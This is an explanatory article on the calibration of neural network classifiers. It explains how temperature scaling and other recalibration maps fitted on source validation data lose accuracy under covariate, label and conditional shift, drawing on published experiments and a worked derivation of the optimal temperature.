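# Why recalibration fitted on in-distribution validation data breaks under dataset shift

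## What does recalibration do, and what does it assume?

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as spam or not spam for an email, or one of a thousand kinds of object for a photograph. Most classifiers in use today are neural networks. The last layer of the network produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The largest probability is the network's confidence in its predicted class, which people and other systems use to make decisions. For example, a hospital can hand a case to a doctor when the confidence in a diagnosis is low, and a self-driving car can rely more on its other sensors when the camera network's confidence drops.

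A network's confidence can be read as a probability only if predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. Many networks don't meet this condition, usually because they are overconfident, meaning that their confidence is higher than their accuracy. Recalibration corrects the probabilities after training without changing the network. It compares confidence with accuracy on labelled examples that the network has not trained on (the validation set), then fits a small function, called the recalibration map, that turns the raw scores into corrected probabilities. This takes little compute and works well on data like the training data. Whether it still works after the data change depends on what the fit does.

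### Measuring calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition for perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where Y is the true class, Ŷ the predicted class and P̂ the confidence. No finite test set can check this at every p, because hardly any two predictions share exactly the same confidence. The common way round the problem is to sort the predictions into bins by confidence and to compare, bin by bin, the average confidence with the share of correct predictions. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average of those gaps, with each bin weighted by its size:

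$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Take 100 predictions and three bins.

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 20 | 0.30 | 7 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 30 | 0.55 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 50 | 0.92 | 39 | 0.78 | 0.14 |

The weighted sum is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.095, so the ECE is 9.5%. This classifier is a little underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the other two. The formula uses absolute values so that errors don't cancel between bins. Over all 100 predictions, the average confidence is 0.685 and the accuracy is 0.61, a difference of only 0.075, because underconfidence in the lowest bin offsets part of the overconfidence in the others. Errors within a bin still cancel, which is one reason a classifier's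 ECE changes with the number of bins.

### Why ECE needs company

Suppose we replace every confidence from the classifier in the table, which is right 61 times in 100, with 0.61. All the predictions then fall in one bin, where confidence equals accuracy, so the ECE is zero. But a sharp photograph and a blurred one now get the same confidence, so it doesn't help in choosing which cases to send to the doctor.

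*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that, on a finite sample, a forecaster who always gives the base rate can get a lower ECE than one who reports the true probability for each input. The second forecaster's predictions are spread over many values, each with only a few outcomes to average, so chance gaps between the predicted probabilities and the observed frequencies add up. Several smoother alternatives to ECE have the same defect.

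Proper scoring rules avoid this problem because their expected value is best when the forecaster gives the true probabilities. The two common ones are the negative log-likelihood (NLL) and the Brier score. NLL is the average of −log of the probability given to the true class. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probabilities and the outcome, coded as 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. Lower is better for both.

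Suppose it rains on 90% of days with a dark morning sky and on 10% of days with a clear one, and the two skies are equally common, so it rains on half of all days. One forecaster says 50% every morning. Another checks the sky and says 90% when it is dark and 10% when it is clear. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.25 and an NLL of 0.69, while the second has a Brier score of 0.09 and an NLL of 0.33.

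The expected value of a proper score splits into two parts, a calibration error and a remainder that statisticians call refinement; *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) gives the general form. For the Brier score on a yes-or-no event, let s be the forecast and c(s) the frequency of the event on the occasions when the forecast is s. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(s - c(s))^2\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[c(s)(1 - c(s))\bigr].$$

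The first term is zero for both rain forecasters, so the whole difference between 0.25 and 0.09 comes from the second. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) points out that the two terms trade off somewhat, because it is harder to be calibrated on more informative forecasts.

The NLL can become infinite on a single confident mistake, and Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) note in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that the Brier score is insensitive to the probabilities of rare events. Both are still useful for judging recalibration. A recalibration map on top of a frozen classifier can't improve the refinement term, because its only input is the classifier's output. So if a proper score improves after recalibration, the calibration must have improved. For that reason, *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of recalibration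 methods with nearly 2,000 experiments, ranks the methods by the drop in Brier score after recalibration and reports ECE only as a diagnostic.

### Three recalibration maps

Platt scaling is for classifiers with two classes. The network has one logit z, and the corrected probability of the positive class is

$$q = \sigma(az + b), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}.$$

The engineer picks a and b to minimise the NLL on the validation set. A value of a below 1 pulls all probabilities towards one half, and b shifts them all in one direction. The shift can change decisions because it moves the point where q crosses one half from z = 0 to z = −b/a.

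Isotonic regression assumes no formula and requires only that a higher score never get a lower corrected probability. Among the functions that meet this requirement, it picks the one with the smallest squared error on the validation set, which is a staircase. With four validation examples at scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and outcomes 0, 1, 0 and 1, the fitted values are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The two middle examples are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and averages their outcomes. This fit has two weaknesses. Scores of 0.4 and 0.6 now get the same probability, which may erase a real distinction (and so worsen the refinement term), and the top step is at 1.0 because of a single example. On the binary tasks in *CalArena*, a smoothed variant that replaces the steps with straight lines does better than the plain staircase.

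Temperature scaling, the most popular of the three for neural networks, divides every logit by one positive number T before the softmax:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A temperature of T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Logits of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at T = 1, and 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 2. As T grows, the probabilities approach equality across classes, and as T shrinks towards zero, the confidence approaches 1. If the logits are unavailable, the logarithms of the original probabilities give the same result.

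The fit is again by NLL on the labelled validation set:

$$\hat{T} = \arg\min_{T>0}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log q_{y_i}(x_i; T),$$

where y_i is the true class of the i-th example. A larger T makes the confident mistakes in the validation set cheaper and the correct predictions dearer. The best T is where the two effects balance, which means that it depends on how often, and how confidently, the network errs on those particular examples. Finding it is easy. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that the loss is convex in 1/T and has a single minimum as long as the network gets at least one validation example wrong. If it gets none wrong, the best temperature is zero, and the corrected network is certain of everything. When the cause is simply a validation set that is too small, temperature scaling makes overconfidence worse, and Mattei and Loureiro suggest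 not letting T fall below 1 as one safeguard.

Temperature scaling doesn't change the predicted class, because dividing every logit by the same positive T preserves their order, and the class with the largest logit gets the largest softmax probability. Accuracy therefore stays exactly the same on any dataset. Isotonic regression doesn't guarantee this with more than two classes. Engineers usually fit one map per class and rescale the results to add up to one, which can change the predicted class. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only map linear in the logits that never changes a predicted class.

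The guarantee comes with a limitation, because the same T applies to every input. T can only make the network more confident everywhere or less confident everywhere.

### What happened in 2017

Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 used the same single parameter to test whether a set of probabilities varied too much or too little. It became standard in deep learning through Guo and colleagues, who reported that the networks of their day were badly calibrated, unlike those of about ten years earlier. Their main example compared two image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour pictures in 100 classes. An old five-layer network was wrong on 44.9% of the test images and had an ECE of 4.9%. A modern 110-layer network was wrong on only 27.8%, but its ECE was 16.5%.

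Guo and colleagues base their explanation on the training loss. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower the NLL by raising its confidence, so its confidence rises without a matching gain in accuracy on new data. They saw the test NLL get worse late in training, while the test error fell from 29% to 27%. Greater depth, greater width, and lighter regularisation were all associated with worse calibration, though they did not claim to have shown a cause.

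Then they fitted six recalibration methods on validation sets and measured ECE, with 15 bins, on test sets. A selection of their results, in per cent:

| Dataset and network | Test error | ECE before | ECE, isotonic regression | ECE, temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 27.83 | 16.53 | 4.99 | 1.26 |
| CIFAR-100, LeNet-5 | 44.92 | 4.85 | 2.35 | 2.02 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 22.31 | 5.48 | 4.77 | 1.86 |
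| 20 News (articles), DAN-3 | 20.06 | 8.02 | 5.52 | 4.11 |
| Reuters (articles), DAN-3 | 2.97 | 0.85 | 1.15 | 0.91 |

Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, reduced one network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. More flexible maps often did worse. Matrix scaling, which multiplies the logits by a matrix of fitted weights, raised the same network's ECE to 25.5%, because it has thousands of parameters and the validation set had only 5,000 images. Guo and colleagues wrote that temperature scaling beat all other methods on the vision tasks, which somewhat overstates their results. On CIFAR-10, for instance, histogram binning, which assigns one fixed probability to each confidence bin, gave the 110-layer network an ECE of 0.58%, compared with 0.83% for temperature scaling.

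ECE alone can make histogram binning look like an improvement even when it makes predictions worse. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, histogram binning lowered the 152-layer network's ECE from 5.5% to 4.4% but raised its NLL from 0.90 to 1.45 and its test error from 22% to 48%.

Temperature scaling is no longer the best recalibration method, even on in-distribution data. In *CalArena*, the best method for problems with more than two classes is a carefully regularised version of matrix scaling. Older, less regularised versions hardly improve on temperature scaling, despite having far more parameters.

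### Where the assumption enters

Guo and colleagues state the assumption that the training, validation and test sets all come from the same distribution. Their experiments satisfied it because they drew the validation and test images from the same collections (for ImageNet, 25,000 images in each set). Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, describe the same convention across post-hoc calibration methods.

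The training and validation data come from the source distribution, and the classifier is used on the target distribution. The objective used to fit T averages over source examples only, so it doesn't depend on the target distribution. As the validation set grows, the fitted T approaches the value that brings the network's probabilities as close to the true source probabilities as tempering allows. More validation data therefore makes T more precise but no more suitable for a different population. Ovadia and colleagues warn that this kind of recalibration can fail under even a mild shift in the inputs.

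Calibration depends on the mix of inputs. Suppose a classifier gives a confidence of 0.8 to some daylight photographs, on which it is right 90% of the time, and to some night photographs, on which it is right half the time. If three in four of these pictures are daylight ones, the accuracy is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 80%, and the calibration at 0.8 is perfect. If the camera then moves to a place where three in four of them are night pictures, the accuracy at the same confidence drops to 60%, even though the classifier and the correct label of each picture are unchanged.

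Dataset shift is any difference between the source and target distributions of inputs X and labels Y. Researchers used many names for it, including "fracture points", until *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder et al., 2012) organized the terminology. Three kinds of shift matter for recalibration.

Covariate shift is a change in P(X), the distribution of the inputs, while P(Y | X), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. The camera that moved is an example. Ovadia and colleagues produce covariate shift artificially by blurring and distorting test photographs without changing their labels.

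Label shift is a change in P(Y), the frequencies of the classes, while P(X | Y), the distribution of inputs within each class, stays the same. *Machine Learning Q and AI* gives the example of a spam filter trained on emails that were half spam, then used where spam is 10% of the mail. Suppose a kind of email had a correct spam probability of 0.8 in the training mix, which is odds of four to one. In the real mix, legitimate mail is nine times as common as spam, so the odds fall to four to nine and the correct probability is about 0.31. Medical writers call this prevalence shift. For example, a cough is more likely to be a sign of a respiratory disease during a pandemic of that disease.

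Conditional shift is a change in P(Y | X). Label shift usually changes P(Y | X) too, as the spam example shows, but that change follows by arithmetic from the class frequencies, whereas conditional shift in general can take any form. Much of the literature calls it concept shift, and often reserves that name for cases in which P(X) does not change. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives the example of lending when the economy or loan policy changes suddenly. An applicant with the same income, debts and payment history is then more likely to default than a year earlier. The applications can look exactly as they did before, and the difference appears only in the repayments, which come in later.

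## How far off are recalibrated classifiers once the data shift?

Researchers measure this by fitting a recalibration map on source data, freezing it, and computing its ECE on labelled target data, using the target labels only for scoring. Comparing this error with the map's error on source data shows how much the shift has worsened calibration, and comparing it with the uncorrected network's error on the same target data shows whether the map still helps. In most published experiments, the frozen map's error after a severe shift is several times its error on source data, though still below that of the uncorrected network. In some, calibration is worse with the map than without it.

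### Distorted photographs

Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison in 2019. They trained two image networks, a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet. After fitting a temperature on clean validation images, they tested each network on 80 distorted copies of its test set, made with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five intensities each. They also trained a network on data from the company Criteo to predict ad clicks, and produced the shift by replacing a growing share of the categorical inputs with random values.

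The table gives the quartiles of ECE, in per cent, over the shifted test sets.

| Dataset | Correction | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | none | 5.7 | 12.7 | 28.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | temperature scaling | 2.2 | 4.9 | 18.0 |
| ImageNet | none | 5.7 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| ImageNet | temperature scaling | 3.1 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Criteo | none | 4.1 | 9.7 | 13.5 |
| Criteo | temperature scaling | 5.5 | 11.3 | 14.9 |

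On the photographs, temperature scaling kept calibration error low under small shifts, but the error rose steeply as the shifts grew more intense. Compared with no correction, temperature scaling still reduced the error, though by a smaller proportion as intensity increased. On CIFAR-10 it removed about 60% of the median error and less than 40% of the error at the upper quartile. On ImageNet it removed about 30% and 20%.

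Part of the remaining error was avoidable. An ensemble, which averages the probabilities of ten separately trained networks, had an upper-quartile error of 11.0% on CIFAR-10 and 5.3% on ImageNet without a recalibration map, but it takes about ten times as much compute as a single network.

At all three quartiles, temperature scaling did worse than no correction on the advertising data. It raised the median Brier score from 0.385 to 0.391 and the median NLL from 0.79 to 0.83. Neither metric uses bins, so the binning in ECE can't explain the result.

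### When a frozen temperature is worse than none

Tomani and colleagues tested more networks and more kinds of distortion, with nine geometric changes for CIFAR-10, such as rotation and zoom, and 19 corruptions for ImageNet. Each type came in ten strengths, starting from the undistorted image. The same nominal strength can reduce accuracy by very different amounts. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 74.5% to 56.8% under the strongest change in brightness and to 6.4% under the strongest change in contrast.

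For each type of distortion, they pooled the images from all ten strengths before computing ECE, then averaged over the types. Pooling can make the errors look smaller than computing ECE separately for each strength, because opposite errors can cancel inside a bin. Suppose a bin at confidence 0.7 holds equal numbers of clean and heavily distorted images, and the network gets 90% of the clean ones and 50% of the distorted ones right. The bin's accuracy is 70%, so it adds nothing to the ECE, although the confidence is 20 points off for both groups. With fixed bins, the pooled ECE is at most the average of the ten separate ECEs and can be far lower.

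The table gives the pooled errors, in per cent, for recalibration maps fitted on clean validation images. The last column is for a version of isotonic regression that never changes the predicted class.

| Network | No correction | Temperature scaling | Isotonic regression | Isotonic, same classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 32.3 | 15.8 | 17.6 | 16.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 20.2 | 17.6 | 19.0 | 17.9 |
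| CIFAR-10, DenseNet121 | 20.6 | 15.1 | 16.8 | 15.2 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetv2 | 15.9 | 15.0 | 16.5 | 14.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 13.0 | 4.9 | 14.2 | 7.2 |
| ImageNet, ResNet152 | 12.9 | 4.3 | 13.5 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 12.2 | 5.1 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet169 | 11.7 | 4.4 | 13.3 | 5.7 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNetB7 | 9.2 | 13.5 | 13.2 | 7.4 |
| ImageNet, Xception | 20.5 | 6.8 | 13.0 | 7.6 |
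| ImageNet, MobileNetv2 | 6.3 | 14.3 | 18.1 | 10.7 |

Temperature scaling helped nine of the eleven networks. The largest gain was on VGG19, a 19-layer network, where it halved the error on CIFAR-10 to 15.8%, which is still large. The errors of 4% to 5% on ImageNet are much lower, but partly because they are pooled across distortion strengths. When Tomani and colleagues plotted the ImageNet results by strength, the standard maps had very low error on undistorted images and became increasingly overconfident as the distortion grew.

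On ImageNet, temperature scaling raised the calibration error of EfficientNetB7 and more than doubled that of MobileNetv2. Both proper scores also got worse, with the Brier score rising from 0.621 to 0.634 for EfficientNetB7 and from 0.745 to 0.767 for MobileNetv2.

The likely reason is that these two networks were underconfident on the source data. The best temperature is then below 1, which raises confidence on every input, including the distorted ones. For example, a two-class network might always give a confidence of 0.70 on source images and be right 78% of the time. A temperature of about 0.67 raises its confidence to 0.78, which matches its accuracy on source images. If its raw confidence on blurred images is 0.60 and its accuracy is 50%, the same temperature raises the confidence to 0.65, and the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 10 points to 15.

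This is an inference, because Tomani and colleagues report neither the fitted temperatures nor the source confidence of the two networks. But it is hard to see another explanation, since they found that networks with standard corrections are overconfident under shift, and a temperature above 1 could only have reduced that overconfidence.

An experiment on chest X-rays did produce a temperature below 1. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026), researchers fitted temperatures on CheXpert, a Stanford collection, and applied them to MIMIC-CXR, from a Boston hospital. ECE improved marginally at best, while confidence on wrong predictions rose in all four combinations of model and disease. Any temperature below 1 does this, but it matters here because a doctor is less likely to check a wrong diagnosis made with high confidence. A small gain in average calibration may not justify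 that risk.

### Satellite images under cloud

The most discouraging results so far come from satellite images. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. Eight were trained on satellite or aerial images and seven on ordinary photographs, and one was a baseline with random filters. The researchers kept each encoder fixed, trained a linear classifier on its output, and fitted the temperature on 400 clean images. They then added synthetic clouds to the test images at five severities, covering from about 20% of the pixels to all of them.

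At the third severity, average accuracy over four datasets fell from 84% to 34%. The satellite-trained encoders had a mean ECE of 3.4% on clean images and 40.0% under cloud, which temperature scaling raised to 40.3%. For the encoders trained on ordinary photographs, it raised mean ECE under cloud from 24.1% to 25.1%.

So the frozen temperature, which had removed a good part of the error in the 2019 experiments on photographs, did not help here. This is probably because the classifiers were calibrated differently before the shift. When a network is strongly overconfident on source data, the fitted temperature is well above 1, which also reduces the overconfidence that the shift adds. The satellite classifiers were already close to calibrated on clean images, so most had fitted temperatures near 1, which change little on any data. If this explanation is right, the benefit of temperature scaling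 under shift depends partly on whether the network's original error happens to be in the same direction as the error from the shift.

The results for single encoders fit this account. At the third severity, temperature scaling raised ECE for ten of the 16 encoders and lowered it for six. Swin-Tiny had the largest rise, from about 9% to 16%, and Prithvi had the largest fall, from about 59% to 52%. These two also had the largest ECE on clean images, 6.4% and 6.2%. If Swin-Tiny was underconfident on clean images and Prithvi was overconfident, temperature scaling would move their ECE under shift in opposite directions, as it did.

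Lehmann and colleagues note that temperature scaling looks better when measured by NLL, which it still improves at the highest severity. At the third severity, however, almost all of the average improvement comes from Prithvi, whose NLL fell by 3.28. Over the other 15 encoders, the average change is close to zero.

### More flexible maps

In experiments by Tomani and colleagues, isotonic regression had a higher error than temperature scaling on ten of the eleven networks, even though it can fit any rising curve and temperature scaling adjusts only a single parameter. On seven of them, it was worse than no correction.

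On ImageNet, isotonic regression raised the 50-layer ResNet's NLL from 2.81 to 7.97, while temperature scaling lowered it to 2.65. This is probably because the lowest steps of isotonic regression's fitted step function are at or near zero, so some true classes get almost no probability. The version of isotonic regression that preserves the predicted class avoids this problem and did better than no correction on ten of the eleven networks, but temperature scaling had a lower error on eight of the eleven.

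The problem is the fitting data rather than the shape of the map. When Tomani and colleagues fitted ordinary isotonic regression on deliberately distorted validation images, the same ResNet's calibration error fell from 14.2% to 3.7%. A flexible map follows the source data more closely, which helps only while new data behave the same way.

### New varieties of familiar things

Blur and cloud visibly degrade an image, but a classifier can also be given clear images of things it was not trained on that belong to one of its classes, such as a new species in a familiar order of animals. This resembles covariate shift, except that the target images include kinds of things absent from the source.

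In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) trained networks to recognise broad categories from some of their subtypes and tested them on others. Their largest dataset, IN-25, has 25 categories from ImageNet, with 383 subtypes used in training and 3,872 held out. On new images of the seen subtypes, a 50-layer ResNet was right 91.0% of the time, with an average confidence of 93.4%. On unseen subtypes, its accuracy fell to 60.7%, but its average confidence fell only to 82.3%.

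They then fitted temperature scaling and vector scaling, which gives each class its own multiplier and added constant, on held-out images of the seen subtypes. The table shows the ECE of the same type of network, in per cent. Living-17 and Nonliving-26 also come from ImageNet, and iNat-25 contains photographs of species from 25 biological orders.

| Dataset | Seen, temperature scaling | Unseen, no correction | Unseen, temperature scaling | Unseen, vector scaling |
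|---|---|---|---|---|
| IN-25 | 1.4 | 21.7 | 17.8 | 16.6 |
| Living-17 | 2.2 | 27.6 | 19.6 | 25.3 |
| Nonliving-26 | 1.6 | 26.5 | 18.7 | 25.0 |
| iNat-25 | 1.4 | 19.3 | 8.3 | 12.5 |

The recalibrated IN-25 network had a calibration error of 1.4% on familiar subtypes and about 13 times that on unseen ones, so a check on familiar subtypes alone would have made its confidence look reliable. Temperature scaling lowered the error on unseen subtypes in all four datasets, by 18% to 57%, but left it higher than on familiar subtypes. This gap also remained with four other types of network, ranging from 3.3 to 19.4 points depending on the network and dataset. Vector scaling, which is more flexible, did worse than temperature scaling on unseen subtypes in three of the four datasets.

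Errors of this size don't depend on the choice of bins. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models that act as judges, warns that ECE with fixed bins can be substantially biased. Su and colleagues recomputed the gaps of their uncorrected networks with equally filled bins, and no gap changed by more than 0.7 points. Both proper scores also got worse on unseen subtypes for every network. Binning bias could still matter for small differences, such as the 0.3 points between the satellite encoders with and without temperature scaling.

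Tests on corrupted images may understate how overconfident classifiers become under dataset shift. Su and colleagues corrupted images of seen subtypes until the uncorrected ResNet lost as much accuracy as it did on unseen subtypes. On IN-25, its confidence fell by 18.6 points on the corrupted images but only 10.8 on the unseen subtypes, so it was about eight points more overconfident on the unseen subtypes for the same loss of accuracy.

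ECE also varied widely across the categories in that average. For dogs, which had 117 subtypes in training, the uncorrected network's ECE was 2.2% on unseen subtypes. For big cats, which had three, it was 81%, because accuracy fell from 96% to 5%. Across the 25 categories, those with fewer training subtypes tended to be more overconfident on new ones. A separate experiment suggests that the variety of subtypes itself makes the difference. With the number of training images per category held constant, increasing the number of subtypes from one to four narrowed the gap in ECE between seen and unseen subtypes from 31 points to 23.

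These networks started from random weights. Each reported figure comes from a single training run, although a second run gave similar gaps. Starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet narrowed the uncorrected gap on IN-25 from 19.2 to 12.8 points.

Su and colleagues also fitted a temperature directly on the unseen subtypes, using their labels, to see whether any single temperature would work there. The best values were about 2 to 3, compared with 1.2 to 1.7 on the seen subtypes, and they reduced ECE on the unseen subtypes to between 2% and 5%. The same temperatures made the network underconfident on the seen subtypes and raised its ECE there to about 10%.

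## Why can a single temperature not follow a fall in accuracy?

The networks that Su and colleagues tested needed a higher temperature on unseen subtypes than on seen ones. The best temperature depends on both the network and the labelled dataset, because the equation that determines it contains the network's logits and accuracy on that dataset. When a shift changes either, the old temperature solves the new equation only by coincidence.

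### The equation that determines T

The derivation is easier with β = 1/T. On n labelled examples, the NLL of the scaled network is

$$L(\beta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(\beta z_{i,y_i} - \log \sum_k e^{\beta z_{ik}}\Bigr),$$

where z_ik is the logit of class k for example i, and y_i is the true class. To find the minimum, we differentiate with respect to β. The term βz gives the logit of the true class. The logarithm gives the average of all the logits, weighted by the scaled probabilities q_k. This is the logit we would see on average if we drew the class at random with those probabilities. Mattei and Loureiro write the slope as

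$$\frac{dL}{d\beta} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(z_{i,y_i} - \sum_k q_k(x_i;T)\, z_{ik}\Bigr).$$

At the minimum the slope is zero, so

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_{i,y_i} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_k q_k(x_i;T)\, z_{ik}.$$

At the fitted temperature T, the average logit of the true class must equal the average logit expected under the scaled softmax. Only the expected logit depends on T, and *Local Temperature Scaling for Probability Calibration* (2020) proves that it moves in one direction as T changes. When T is close to zero, nearly all the weight is on each example's largest logit, and as T grows, the weighted average falls towards the plain average of the logits. The two averages can therefore be equal at only one T. If the true class's logit is on average no higher than the plain average, no finite positive T is high enough to make them equal.

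The labels affect the fit only through the left side of the equation, which is a single number. Two datasets with the same logits and the same average true-class logit therefore get the same T, even if the network gets different examples wrong. Guo and colleagues prove that, among all the probabilities that satisfy the equation for a given set of logits, temperature scaling gives those with the highest entropy, meaning those spread most evenly over the classes.

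Mattei and Loureiro also rearrange the equation to show that, at the best T, the NLL equals the average entropy of the scaled probabilities. That entropy is the NLL the network would have if its probabilities were correct. Guo and colleagues observed this equality on the CIFAR-100 validation set after temperature scaling. The NLL and the entropy can differ on any dataset other than the one used to fit T.

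### A worked example

Take a network with two classes whose logit for the predicted class always exceeds the other logit by the same amount, m. The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so we can set the two logits to m and 0. If the accuracy is a, the true class has the logit m in a share a of the examples and the logit 0 in the rest, and the left side of the equation is am. The right side is qm, where q is the scaled confidence. The equation therefore reduces to q = a. Since q = 1/(1 + e^(−m/T)), the best temperature is

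$$T = \frac{m}{\ln\bigl(a/(1-a)\bigr)}.$$

Suppose that on source data m is 4.0 and the accuracy is 0.90. The best temperature is then 4.0/ln 9 = 1.82, which lowers the confidence from 0.98 to 0.90. The table shows how this fixed temperature performs under three shifts.

| Data | Logit gap m | Accuracy | Confidence, no correction | Confidence at T = 1.82 | Overconfidence at T = 1.82 | Temperature needed |
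|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 4.0 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.90 | none | 1.82 |
| Shift A | 3.5 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 7 points | 2.52 |
| Shift B | 3.5 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 27 points | 8.63 |
| Shift C | 3.0 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 29 points | 14.95 |

The frozen temperature still helps under all three shifts. Without it, the network would be overconfident by 17 points under shift A, 37 under B and 40 under C. The temperature removes 10 or 11 points under each shift, which is 58% of the error under A but less than 30% under B and C. Ovadia and colleagues saw the same pattern on distorted photographs.

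A and B have the same logits and so the same confidence, but the temperature that calibrates B is more than three times as high. The two shifts differ only in accuracy, and no method can tell them apart without labels, as proved in the next section.

Under A, the frozen temperature gives an NLL of 0.52, close to the 0.50 that the best temperature would give. Under B, the frozen temperature gives an NLL of 0.91, although the entropy of the recalibrated probabilities is only 0.38. Predicting 50% every time would give 0.69, so under B the recalibrated probabilities are worse than an uninformative forecast.

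The frozen temperature stays correct only if the logit gap falls from 4.0 to about 2.5 when accuracy falls to 0.80, and to about 0.7 when accuracy falls to 0.60. The network's confidence must therefore fall on its own as much as its accuracy does, and fitting the temperature does not make that happen. Real networks usually become less confident on shifted data, but not by enough, as Su and colleagues found on unseen subtypes.

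The fall in confidence is also a poor guide to the fall in accuracy. Zou, Deng and Zheng (2023), in *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift*, tested a 152-layer ResNet on two image sets that cover 200 of the ImageNet classes. ImageNet-R contains artificial renditions of objects, and ImageNet-Adversarial contains pictures chosen because a smaller ResNet found them hard. The network's average confidence was 29% lower on the renditions than on ordinary calibration images, and 32% lower on the adversarial set. With a frozen temperature, however, the ECE was 10.5% on the renditions and 42.6% on the adversarial set. Since confidence fell by nearly the same proportion on both, accuracy must have been far lower on the adversarial set than on the renditions.

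### Why published temperatures are smaller

The temperatures needed under shifts B and C look extreme. *Privacy Preserving Recalibration under Domain Shift* (2020) searches only temperatures between 0.5 and 3.0, because the best one always seemed to fall within that range.

Most of the difference comes from the number of classes. With two classes, an accuracy of 0.55 is barely better than guessing, so the probabilities must be almost equal, which takes a very high temperature. With a thousand classes, an accuracy of 0.55 is far better than guessing. If the predicted class's logit exceeds K − 1 equal logits by m, the same derivation gives

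$$T = \frac{m}{\ln\bigl((K-1)\,a/(1-a)\bigr)}.$$

Suppose accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.55 and the logit gap stays the same. The best temperature rises about elevenfold with two classes, but only by 28% with a thousand. With the old temperature, confidence stays at 0.90, so the calibration error is 35 points in both cases. Keeping the old temperature can therefore cause a large calibration error even when the best temperature has changed only a little.

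For the IN-25 experiment, with 25 classes and accuracies of 91.0% and 60.7%, the formula gives a rise of about 50%. This roughly matches the increase that Su and colleagues found across their datasets, although real networks don't have equal logits for all the wrong classes.

### Changing only the share of wrong predictions

*A Novel Unsupervised Post-Processing Calibration Method for DNNS* (2019) argued that the best temperature depends on the balance between correctly classified and misclassified examples. It also argued that a calibration set from the test domain would make temperature scaling robust to a shift, but that labelling one is hard.

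Zou and colleagues tested the effect of this balance. They define the difficulty of a dataset, for a given network, as the number of wrong predictions divided by the number of right ones. For their 152-layer ResNet, 25,000 ImageNet calibration images had a difficulty of 0.2723, equivalent to an accuracy of 78.6%. Its NLL was close to zero on most of the images it got right and much higher on those it got wrong, so the share of wrong predictions strongly affects the total loss.

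They then selected images from this calibration set to make new sets of different difficulty. On each set they fitted two recalibration methods, temperature scaling and a method that fits a smooth curve called a spline, and they measured ECE on ordinary ImageNet test images. Both methods worked well when the fitting set was about as difficult as the original set, and worse when its difficulty was very different. The network and the test images were the same throughout, and the fitting images came from the usual source.

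Zou and colleagues multiply the logits by their temperature instead of dividing by it, so their T is the reciprocal of the one used here. They report calibration errors for these sets but not the fitted temperatures, though the direction of the temperature change follows from the optimality condition. Adding wrong predictions lowers the average logit of the true class, so the expected logit on the other side of the condition must also fall. This requires a larger divisor, or a smaller multiplier in their notation.

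Selecting images in this way changes the accuracy but leaves the logits of the right and wrong predictions unchanged. A real shift usually changes both, so difficulty alone doesn't determine the temperature. In the worked example, an accuracy of 0.80 needs a temperature of 2.52 when the logit gap is 3.5, and 2.89 when the gap stays at 4.0. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty is only one aspect of a shift, though they base their recalibration method, the adaptive calibrator ensemble, on it. The method combines a calibrator fitted on easy data with one fitted on hard data.

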